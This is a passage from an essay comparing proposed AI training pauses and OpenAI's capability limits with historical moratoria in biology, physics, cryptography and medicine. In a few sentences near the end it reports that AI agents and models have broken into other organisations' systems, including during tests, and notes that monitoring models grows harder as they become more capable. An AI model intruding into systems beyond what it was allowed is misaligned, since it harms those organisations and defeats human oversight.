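Amodei argues for slowing down without stopping. He claims that the risks depend on how people build AI, and writes in his second essay that developers can make them very small with the right choices. He argues that a pause would deny people large benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that a company can more easily set an example that others copy if it stays at the frontier. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever believed that it could not build AI safely.

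Lifland argues for almost the opposite timing. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. It wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

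The main disagreement is about how long safety work will take. Amodei speaks of gaining a year or two, while Lifland expects to need many years. But even one year could use up the lead he estimates America has over China. To give American companies the time he wants, his plan therefore needs either talks to get China to slow down too or tighter export controls to put it further behind.

In thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but complains that Amodei does not explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if it can't be. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant developer joined it. The answer matters because an enforced agreement would satisfy someone who is only worried about stopping alone, but not someone who thinks the benefits of continuing outweigh the risks.

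Anthropic's commercial plans also discourage a long pause. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to have its models help build better ones, and as warning that it will lose to its rivals if it can't. David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that Anthropic was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. He called this a governance issue rather than an ordinary technology risk. The founders have the votes to stop, but they have committed the company to enormous contracts for computing power, which it has to pay for whether or not it is training anything.

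### OpenAI's common limits

On the day Amodei announced the delay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. They would apply limits even to a perfectly aligned system, because people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

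Altman and Brockman's reason for common standards is the same as in the game. They want progress to continue without putting cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*). OpenAI says it now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Pausing would be less risky if it could see that they did.

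OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds by combining other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half, and the correct word after that a probability of one eighth, its perplexity on those two words is 4, the same as if it had picked at random from four words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its progress on it, although the figures are commercially sensitive.

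Publishing perplexity figures would help rivals see how fast OpenAI is moving, which is a useful step towards verification. But perplexity has weaknesses as a basis for limits. It depends on the text used for the test, so companies would have to agree on that text and keep it out of their training data. A limit on perplexity alone would also not stop companies from rewarding a model for success at tasks, which can make it much better at them without making it any better at predicting text.

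OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, which it says has become harder as models have become more capable. It has not proposed a number for that threshold, a date, or anyone to enforce it. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to commit to the same. A company could make this commitment and continue training, because the commitment does not specify how to recognise that control is about to be lost, or who would then tell the company to stop.

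## Do the pauses in biology carry over to AI?

Several times since the 1970s, biologists have had to decide who could stop a line of research and when it could resume. People who want AI companies to slow down often cite these pauses as proof that scientists can stop. Most of these biologists worked at universities on government grants, so the pauses also show how much a pause depends on who pays for the research.

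| What stopped | Who stopped it | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three types of gene-splicing experiment | Biologists, voluntarily | July 1974 to February 1975 | Agreement on safety rules at Asilomar |
| The riskier gene-splicing work in Cambridge, Massachusetts | The city council | July 1976 to February 1977 | A citizens' board recommended safeguards |
| Making bird flu spread more easily between mammals | 39 flu researchers, voluntarily | January 2012 to January 2013 | The researchers decided that conditions were good enough |
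| US funding for making flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous | The White House | October 2014 to December 2017 | A new review process |
| US funding for a wider class of dangerous experiments | The president | Since May 2025 | Nothing yet: a standing ban followed in July 2026 |
| Work towards mirror bacteria | Scientists in the field | Since December 2024 | Nothing as of May 2026 |

### Recombinant DNA

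Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford combined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The group planned to put the new molecule into living *E. coli* next. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, told Berg that this could be dangerous, and Berg dropped the experiment after talking to colleagues.

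The following year Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, described a method that made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at the conference where he spoke voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy set up a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee asked researchers to hold off on certain experiments until an international meeting could assess them. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that nobody enforced the request, but everyone seems to have complied, including people who disagreed with it. The committee had kept its list of experiments short, partly so that other scientists would accept it.

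The pause ended in February 1975 with a four-day meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) puts the attendance at 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, and a handful of lawyers and journalists. A few commercial organisations also took part. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that increased with the apparent danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria, and to keep deferring the riskiest experiments. Fear helped them agree, because on the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, had explained what might happen to them and their institutions if the research hurt somebody.

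In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines and made compliance a condition of its funding. The NIH paid for most of the research, so almost every university biologist had to comply. Companies did not have to, and many people expected them to ignore the guidelines. According to Grace, they apparently always complied, and more rigorously than most university laboratories. They had more money to spend on safety and were under social pressure. Grace relies partly on what participants remembered decades later, but her account is evidence against the idea that companies are always the careless ones.

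The companies soon had much more at stake. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and by 1978 its scientists had used recombinant DNA to make human insulin. Congress considered restricting the research, but Berg believes people stopped wanting a ban once they saw commercial prospects. The NIH relaxed its guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated, and by 2015 they placed few constraints on the work.

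The research turned out to be fairly safe, so nobody found out whether a profitable industry would have accepted stricter rules. In 2008 Berg advised publicly funded scientists to agree on regulation with the public early, because once company scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late".

The lack of danger also makes it hard to judge the precautions. Scientists had expected the weakened *E. coli* to die outside the laboratory, but it proved hardier than that. The moratorium is therefore good evidence that scientists can stop for seven months, but little evidence of whether they could have given up a line of research that really was dangerous.

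### The citizens of Cambridge

In the summer of 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor feared a plague, and scientists argued publicly for and against the laboratory. The city halted the riskier work and set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, whose members included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research go ahead with safeguards much like those from Asilomar.

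The council turned this into an ordinance in 1977. It applied to every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for the research, so it closed the gap in the NIH guidelines there. The board's members were not experts and reached much the same answer as the experts had, but they had the power to say no, which nobody outside science had at Asilomar.

### Bird flu

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two university teams announced that they had made it spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The US government funded both, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. *Principals, Agents, and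 the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier describing his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

The teams had already submitted their papers when the government asked its biosecurity advisers, who had no power to stop publication, to review them. The advisers first recommended removing details that could help somebody misuse the work. In March 2012 they changed their minds and supported publishing revised versions of both papers, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to six. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, explains that the United States had no general policy for such research, so nobody had weighed the risk of a pandemic before the government paid for the experiments.

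In January 2012 the two lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They defended the work as safe and important but acknowledged the public concern. They extended the pause to a year, then ended it, saying that the conditions for resuming had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. This pause was voluntary and public, like the one in 1974, but the researchers who wanted to do the experiments also decided when it was safe to resume.

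In 2014 government laboratories reported several accidents, including live anthrax sent out by mistake, forgotten vials of smallpox, and mild flu samples contaminated with H5N1. That October the White House stopped funding "gain-of-function" research that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. (The term can also mean any experiment that gives an organism a new property, which has caused much confusion.) NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) marked the end of the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a new review process. The funding pause lasted more than three times as long as the researchers' own pause because the researchers could not end it themselves.

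The department then reviewed only four proposals in about seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous part of another, and rejected the last. But when other researchers surveyed biosafety professionals, 63 out of 361 said that their institutions did work that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Epstein thinks that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review. A funding condition can therefore fail even for researchers who take the money, if they and their funder decide that it does not apply to them.

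### How far the new ban reaches

President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. It also gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for controlling such research done without federal money, and to propose any legislation they would need.

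The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026, more than eight months after the 180 days had run out. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment that could seriously harm society, including those that make a pathogen more harmful, help it spread or escape vaccines, or bring back an extinct one. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law, and a working group will explore how to manage private research.

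The ban does reach some private work indirectly. A university or company that takes federal money for life sciences has to report dangerous experiments that somebody else pays for, and one that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. A company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight. Epstein explains that the White House did not extend the rules to everyone because the executive branch needs authority from Congress to regulate research that private organisations fund and conduct. A president who wanted to pause frontier AI training would face the same difficulty.

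The policy also does not restrict most purely computational research. Researchers may use software to design a new virus, but may not use federal money to build it if it meets the definition. This limit is sensible while building a virus remains difficult, but it does little about an AI company whose model helps other people design one.

Even supporters of stricter oversight have doubts about the policy's wording. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted tighter control, as saying the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function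 Policy* (2026) also reports a concern that the restrictions will leave the United States less prepared for outbreaks. A moratorium on "dangerous" AI research would need a more precise definition than this policy's to avoid stopping the safety research it was meant to allow time for.

### Were the academics careful?

Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, thinks his academic colleagues were reckless. He argues that Fouchier and Kawaoka's promises to help predict the next pandemic were science fiction, given what virologists already knew about how viruses evolve. He is equally critical of the government scientists who recreated the 1918 flu virus. He objects that anyone can now look up its genome, and that the promised better vaccines have not appeared.

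Wain-Hobson says in *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm* that virologists avoid criticising each other's experiments because the person they criticise may later help to judge their grant applications. He calls the result "a tacit non-aggression pact with society being the loser". He thinks scientists should refuse to make new pathogens, and he welcomed the 2026 policy.

He exaggerates when he says that nobody speaks out. In 2014 a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group publicly asked for a halt to the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until somebody had properly assessed the risks. Fouchier, Kawaoka and others replied as Scientists for Science that such research was essential and could be done safely. But the incentive he describes is real, because a grant can discourage a scientist from warning about risks much as a salary can. The gap between Epstein's four reviews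 and the 63 survey answers is at least consistent with that incentive.

Self-deception may matter as much as money. Grace reports that Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer, who all took part in the recombinant DNA debate, noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. Pollack admitted he would probably have explained away his concerns about Berg's experiment if it had been his own. An AI company that judges its own model is in the same position, with more money at stake.

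### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things use only one form of each: their DNA is right-handed and the building blocks of their proteins are left-handed. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria all work by fitting the shapes of natural molecules, so they might do little against mirror bacteria, which could spread unchecked.

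In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about the risks of mirror bacteria and argued that nobody should create them. The first author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four lead researchers on a large US government grant for work towards a mirror cell. Scientists have since met in Manchester and Paris to discuss the risks. Rahul Matthan, a lawyer, wrote in *Mint* in May 2026 that the moratorium had held.

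This is a bigger sacrifice than the one in 1974, because scientists gave up a goal and not just a few months of work. But the 2024 warning put mirror life at least a decade away, so nobody has yet had to turn down a discovery that was within reach. The moratorium was also voluntary at first. The 2026 US policy now includes mirror organisms in its funding ban, but a privately funded laboratory could still try to make one, and scientists disagree about whether governments should prohibit the work now.

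### Matthan's five conditions

Matthan asked why a small group of biologists had managed to stop their field when famous AI researchers could not stop theirs. He listed five conditions that he believes made the mirror-life moratorium hold, and suggested that it might have failed if any one had been missing. He argues that AI meets none of them. He derived the conditions from a single success, so the pause on recombinant DNA research is a useful check on whether a pause needs all five.

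When biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, they did not agree that the harm would be impossible to contain. Scientists often called the hazards speculative, and Watson signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind. They stopped because they did not know how dangerous the experiments were, and started again because they thought they could contain the hazards. People working on AI also disagree. Most AI companies think they can make their systems safe, while the AI Futures Project thinks this would take many years. If uncertainty was enough for a short pause in 1974, disagreement does not rule one out now.

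*No commercial money has gone into the dangerous capability.* Recombinant DNA was a borderline case. A few companies were involved at Asilomar, and in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the method that Boyer had developed with Stanley Cohen. But Genentech did not exist yet, and few people would have lost their savings if the experiments had never resumed. AI does not meet this condition at all. Biologists kept their salaries during the pause, but an AI company that stops training still has to pay for its computers and explain itself to investors. This is probably the hardest of the five differences to overcome.

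*The community is small enough to coordinate.* Biologists met this condition in 1974. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, thinks the field's small size made agreement easier, and that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make it harder today. Matthan describes the AI community as large, multinational and divided. That is true of AI researchers as a whole, but only a handful of companies can train a frontier model. Boyer's method, by contrast, put the risky experiments within reach of almost any molecular biologist. A pause limited to the largest training runs would therefore need fewer parties to agree than the 1974 moratorium did. Its organisers would have to bring in more parties later, as cheaper computers and better methods let others catch up.

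*No country has staked its position on getting there first.* No government was publicly racing to develop recombinant DNA, but the Soviet Union was secretly setting up a biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. When historians say that everyone observed the moratorium, they mean the scientists whose work they could see. AI fails this condition because the United States and China both treat leadership in AI as a national goal, and President Trump has refused to support a slowdown. A secret programme would also be as hard to rule out as it was in the 1970s.

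*The pioneers are willing to abandon their own work.* Berg gave up his experiment, and both Boyer and Cohen signed the 1974 letter. None of them had to leave the field, though, and Cohen later voted against the statement that came out of Asilomar. Matthan points out that in AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for caution, but the people who mattered, the company founders, were pressing ahead. His point was fair in May 2026. Since then, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have both called for a slower pace, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model. This is a real change, but neither man has offered to abandon any of his work.

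The 1974 moratorium held even though recombinant DNA failed the first of Matthan's conditions and only partly met some of the others. The conditions look too strict for a pause of a few months, but may be about right for a permanent one, which nobody attempted in 1974.

Matthan also objects that AI speeds up research in biology, immunology and other fields, so a broad pause would slow them all down. This is a good argument against stopping all AI work, but a weaker one against a narrow moratorium, such as the 1974 ban on three types of experiment. Matthan accepts that the mirror-life approach might suit a few special cases. One of his examples is AI that designs organisms without human help, which is close to what the 2026 policy leaves out.

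### The case for the comparison

Fear of falling behind is the strongest reason to compare biologists with AI companies. In *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause*, a report for NPR's *Planet Money*, Fountain (2026) describes the AI race as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. Biologists faced a similar problem in 1974 but still managed to stop, even though any group that kept working could have made discoveries while the others waited.

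A breach of the biologists' moratorium was easier to detect than a breach of a pause by an AI company would be. A biologist who broke the moratorium could gain very little without publishing the result, and publishing it would have revealed the breach. In the game between two laboratories, this makes the chance of detection close to 100%, so even a mild penalty, such as the anger of colleagues, can be enough to deter a breach. An AI company can train a model in private and earn money from it without saying when it was trained. Secrecy about research therefore makes a pause harder to keep, even when a company has good reasons for the secrecy. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could give AI research some of the visibility that biology had.

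El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026) notes that warnings about new techniques used to come from scientists and now come from the heads of large companies. These executives have more power than Berg had, since each can stop a whole company's training with one decision. But Berg's committee asked others to join a pause that its members were already prepared to observe, while most of the executives have asked for a rule that would start later.

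An opinion piece in Observer argues that Cambridge found a way between reckless acceleration and prohibition, and that citizens' assemblies could do the same for AI. It also credits the city's clear rules with attracting the biotechnology companies that now surround Kendall Square. The rules evidently did not drive the companies away, but under almost any rules, companies would have wanted to hire graduates from nearby Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

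Cambridge could control Harvard's laboratory because Harvard was not going to move. A city that restricted AI training would probably lose the data centre to another city, so an assembly would need a national government to act on its advice. The more useful lesson may be that ordinary people can weigh a technical risk sensibly if they have time, evidence and access to experts who disagree. Much of the debate about who should control AI leaves them out, because it assumes the choice is between companies and officials.

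### Who chose the questions at Asilomar

Blue and Hogan think Asilomar is a bad model even for biology, because it let a small group of experts define the problem as a technical one (how to contain new organisms) and then offer the solution. Wider questions, such as what the research was for and who would profit from it, never came up for decision. The public and regulators could only respond to what the scientists had already settled.

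Grace's history supports much of this. The organisers deliberately excluded the genetic engineering of people and most discussion of military uses. They did not expect agreement, so they planned to issue their conclusions without a vote and held one only when participants insisted. The participants overwhelmingly backed the recommendations, but the organisers edited the text afterwards and declined to publish one working group's dissent at length alongside it. Many of those present also wanted to keep control away from the government, so the moratorium was a way for scientists to avoid regulation as well as an act of restraint.

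Berg and another organiser, David Baltimore, defend the narrow agenda, saying it made the meeting succeed. Molecular biologists could settle a question about containment in four days, but they could not have settled the ethics of altering human beings. Both sides may be right, because a narrow question makes agreement easier but also gives the people who choose it a great deal of control over the answer.

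At a follow-up meeting in 2000, many veterans of Asilomar joined philosophers, lawyers and officials, and those present agreed that the Asilomar model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinions had become polarised, and scientists now had commercial interests that made their judgement harder to trust. The participants wanted future discussions to include a broader range of people.

AI researchers borrowed the model anyway. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter in 2023, held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar, where participants produced 23 voluntary principles for AI. Blue and Hogan complain that leading critics of the industry were missing and that people with a financial interest in AI took part. They also think the principles promoted speculation about distant dangers over existing harms, such as surveillance and discrimination.

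Their complaint about who attended is stronger than their complaint about the dangers. They wrote in 2024, when it was still mostly speculation that AI agents would break into other companies' systems, but this has since happened. The institute's 2023 letter also asked governments to step in if necessary, so it was not simply a plea for self-regulation.

Their criticism applies better to what companies are proposing now. OpenAI plans to base limits on AI partly on perplexity. This would turn a question about how much power people should give machines into a technical measurement, which the companies understand better than anyone else.

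### Embryo editing

Editing human embryos is the closest biological parallel to AI, because scientists called for restraint while privately funded companies were entering the field. Changes to an embryo's DNA, including mistakes, can pass to all the descendants of the person it becomes.

In 2015 Berg helped to organise another meeting in California, on new tools that made such editing much easier. The participants, who included lawyers and ethicists as well as scientists, strongly discouraged anyone from using the tools to start a pregnancy. Three years later He Jiankui, a researcher at a university in Shenzhen, did so and announced the birth of twin girls. Scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

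He was an academic, and the norm did not stop him. Most researchers who could have done the same held back, but as with the rabbits in Australia, one who did not was enough to break the norm. In 2019 a group of prominent scientists, again including Berg, called for a global moratorium on using edited embryos to start pregnancies. In May 2025 two professional societies for gene and cell therapy and an industry trade association jointly called for a ten-year moratorium. Companies that treat existing patients have good reason to want a moratorium, since a scandal over edited babies could damage the whole field.

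In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced they would work on embryo editing. Preventive had raised about $30 million and said it would first study whether the technique could be made safe. The call for a moratorium did not bind either company, and neither needed a grant from anyone who supported it.

American law is a much bigger obstacle for companies. Since December 2015, Congress has used the annual funding law for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to prevent the agency from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a deliberately edited embryo. A company cannot lawfully run such a trial in the United States without the agency's permission. However, Congress has to renew the clause every year, and a company could still look for a country with weaker rules. A separate ban on federal funding for research that destroys embryos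 does not affect a company with its own investors.

By the end of 2025 neither start-up had announced a pregnancy. Both could use private money for laboratory research on embryos, but neither could lawfully start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the United States. Amodei's plan would give the government roughly this control over frontier models. An edited embryo can't affect anyone until somebody transfers it to a womb, so a regulator can wait until then to refuse. But a model can do harm before its release. AI models have already broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and a rule that applied only at release would come too late to prevent that.

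## What physics, cryptography and medicine show about disclosure and review

Biologists who paused their research gave up experiments, whereas physicists, cryptographers and medical researchers have argued more often about disclosing results they already had and about who should check their work. Their cases help to separate the effect of a researcher's employer from the effect of the rules. If the employer matters most, academics and companies should behave differently under the same rule, but if the rule matters most, both should change their behaviour when the rule changes.

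### Physicists who kept fission secret

In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, heard that scientists had split the uranium nucleus with a neutron. If each split released two neutrons, and each of those split another nucleus, about 80 rounds would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium. Szilard did not want Germany to learn how many neutrons fission released.

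Szilard was largely independent of any employer. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, he was a guest at Columbia University and paid for his experiments with borrowed money. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) reconstructs his campaign for secrecy from letters and interviews. In 1935 Szilard had proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien, and when he patented his ideas to control their use, they suspected him of wanting money.

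Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, answered Szilard's first request for secrecy with "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality. But in March both men found that fission does release neutrons, and Hitler invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi agreed to accept a majority decision, and the Columbia physicists asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay publishing the papers they had just sent. The journal could certify when it had received the papers, so the physicists would not lose credit for the discovery. A laboratory in Washington and two prominent British physicists promised to cooperate.

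Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris did not agree to withhold its results. It had already published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Szilard had written to Joliot in February, but only to explain a cable that might follow, and when none came the French assumed that he had dropped the idea. The actual request arrived at the end of March. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. His team also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees, and feared that it would struggle to raise money for industrial nuclear power if others published first. An American press release had wrongly reported that a Washington team had made the same discovery about neutrons weeks earlier, so the finding no longer seemed secret.

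On 22 April Joliot's French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, which began to support uranium research. Joliot was an academic, but he wanted to be first and to attract money for a new industry, as a company might.

A year later, largely the same group of physicists did withhold their results. Szilard held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, made the same request. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper that, without his realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element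 later named plutonium.

In June 1940 the *Physical Review* nevertheless printed a Berkeley paper on the first step of that route. Its authors had not seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin win support for a plan he had just begun sending to journal editors. Editors would pass papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which approved harmless ones for publication and circulated the rest among a few researchers. The committee expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. The government took no part beyond an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

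Most of these physicists had the same employers as in 1939. But the war had made the danger much easier to believe in, and Breit's committee protected authors' credit, which Szilard thought mattered most to young physicists. He had also suggested paying them for the papers they gave up. The committee needed the consent of only a few editors because nearly every important American physics paper passed through the *Physical Review*. AI research has no such bottleneck because researchers can post preprints.

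The secrecy may have mattered a great deal. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Weart thinks Fermi's figure might have changed their approach. Some later historians are less sure, because German officials seem to have known that purer carbon might work and thought it too expensive.

People who worry about advanced AI have studied Szilard for guidance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, commissioned Katja Grace to write a history of his efforts. Its *New report* (2015) explained that the institute wanted to know whether he had reduced the risk and whether his story held lessons for AI. AI Impacts, a research group, lists his secret patent as an example of acting early on a danger. *The scientists, the statesmen and the bomb* reviews a more pessimistic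 report, in which Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue that the atomic scientists failed to influence how governments used the bomb, and draws strong parallels with AI. Both lessons fit the history, since the physicists could control what their journals printed but had no comparable power over the weapon.

### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

In cryptography, a large company agreed to keep a discovery secret before academics had made many that might need secrecy. In 1974, IBM researchers designing the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened their design against it but told nobody else, at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. People who designed other ciphers had no warning for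 over 15 years, until two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the method around 1990. One of IBM's designers confirmed in 1994 that the company had known about it since 1974.

Academics began to publish strong encryption methods in the 1970s. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the conflict that followed. In 1977 the IEEE, an engineering society, received a letter warning that papers at its upcoming symposium might break arms export law. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own. Martin Hellman of Stanford, whose group was due to speak, had already asked the NSA which subjects to avoid, but its staff would not say. The symposium went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that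 the universities would support them in court.

The government treated academic and commercial inventors similarly. It ordered George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It also issued a secrecy order to three engineers in Seattle for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. It withdrew both orders in 1978 after public protests.

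The NSA also tried to influence grants. In 1980 it told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's academic computer science, that publishing the likely results of two proposed projects would harm national security. The NSA suggested that the researchers, Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, talk to it about funding. The NSF paid for both projects itself, but required Adleman to let it review any result that might need classification and to wait up to 60 days before publishing. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this wording and negotiated a different version. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA and other experts at the same time, so the agency could comment without delaying publication.

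The Encryption Compendium explains that the NSA had also asked Congress to restrict publication, and turned to voluntary review when that failed. A study group made up of academics and the NSA's lawyer proposed that authors send manuscripts to the agency when they submitted them to a journal. Authors could appeal the agency's advice to a committee of five, or ignore the process entirely. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought that nobody could reliably separate basic research from its applications, and that a voluntary system might become compulsory. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It objected to two and settled both cases with the authors.

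The NSA still feared that a "blockbuster" paper would be published despite the voluntary system. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article, soon concluded that the system had failed. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Xerox agreed, but somebody gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. A company that needs export licences and government contracts has more reason than a professor to grant such a request.

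Export law still threatened academics. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) describes how the government could treat a talk as an export if foreigners were in the audience. The government eventually lost most of this control. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program and won in two courts. Software companies also lobbied for looser rules so that they could sell strong encryption abroad, and in 2000 the government relaxed the rules.

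Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the NSA's voluntary review. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and the agency understood the subject thoroughly. At one working day per paper, about 200 experts would need a year to read the nearly 45,000 papers in arXiv's main AI category in 2025. Prior review of AI papers would therefore have to cover only a short list of subjects, as Breit's committee did.

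### Drug companies and their failed trials

Medical journals were also missing papers, in this case ones that would have hurt sales. According to The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, the company now called GlaxoSmithKline concealed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts. New York's attorney general sued the company in 2004, and it agreed to publish summaries of its trials.

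Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed drugs for the FDA, measured how common the problem was. In a 2008 paper, he and his colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with what had appeared in journals. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's view of the result | Published in line with that view | Published as if favourable | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
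| Favourable (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Unfavourable or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those (94%) appeared favourable. The FDA had judged only 38 of the 74 (51%) favourable. The journal articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective, on average, than the FDA's data did. Turner and his colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from companies not submitting papers and how much from journals rejecting them, but rejection does not explain the 11 trials that appeared in journals with a more favourable result than the FDA's.

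Journal editors acted before Congress. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial only if its sponsor had registered it publicly before enrolling patients. The deadline for trials already under way was September 2005. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register, rose by 73%. Registration lets outsiders see that a trial took place and ask what happened to it, though it does not force anyone to publish the results.

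The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 required sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the main data, whether or not the treatment worked. A rule that took effect in 2017 specified which trials the law covered. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day, and Zarin (2016) noted that an institution that breaks the law can also lose federal grants. Because the same rule applies to companies and universities, it offers an unusually good way to compare the two.

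### Companies and universities under the same law

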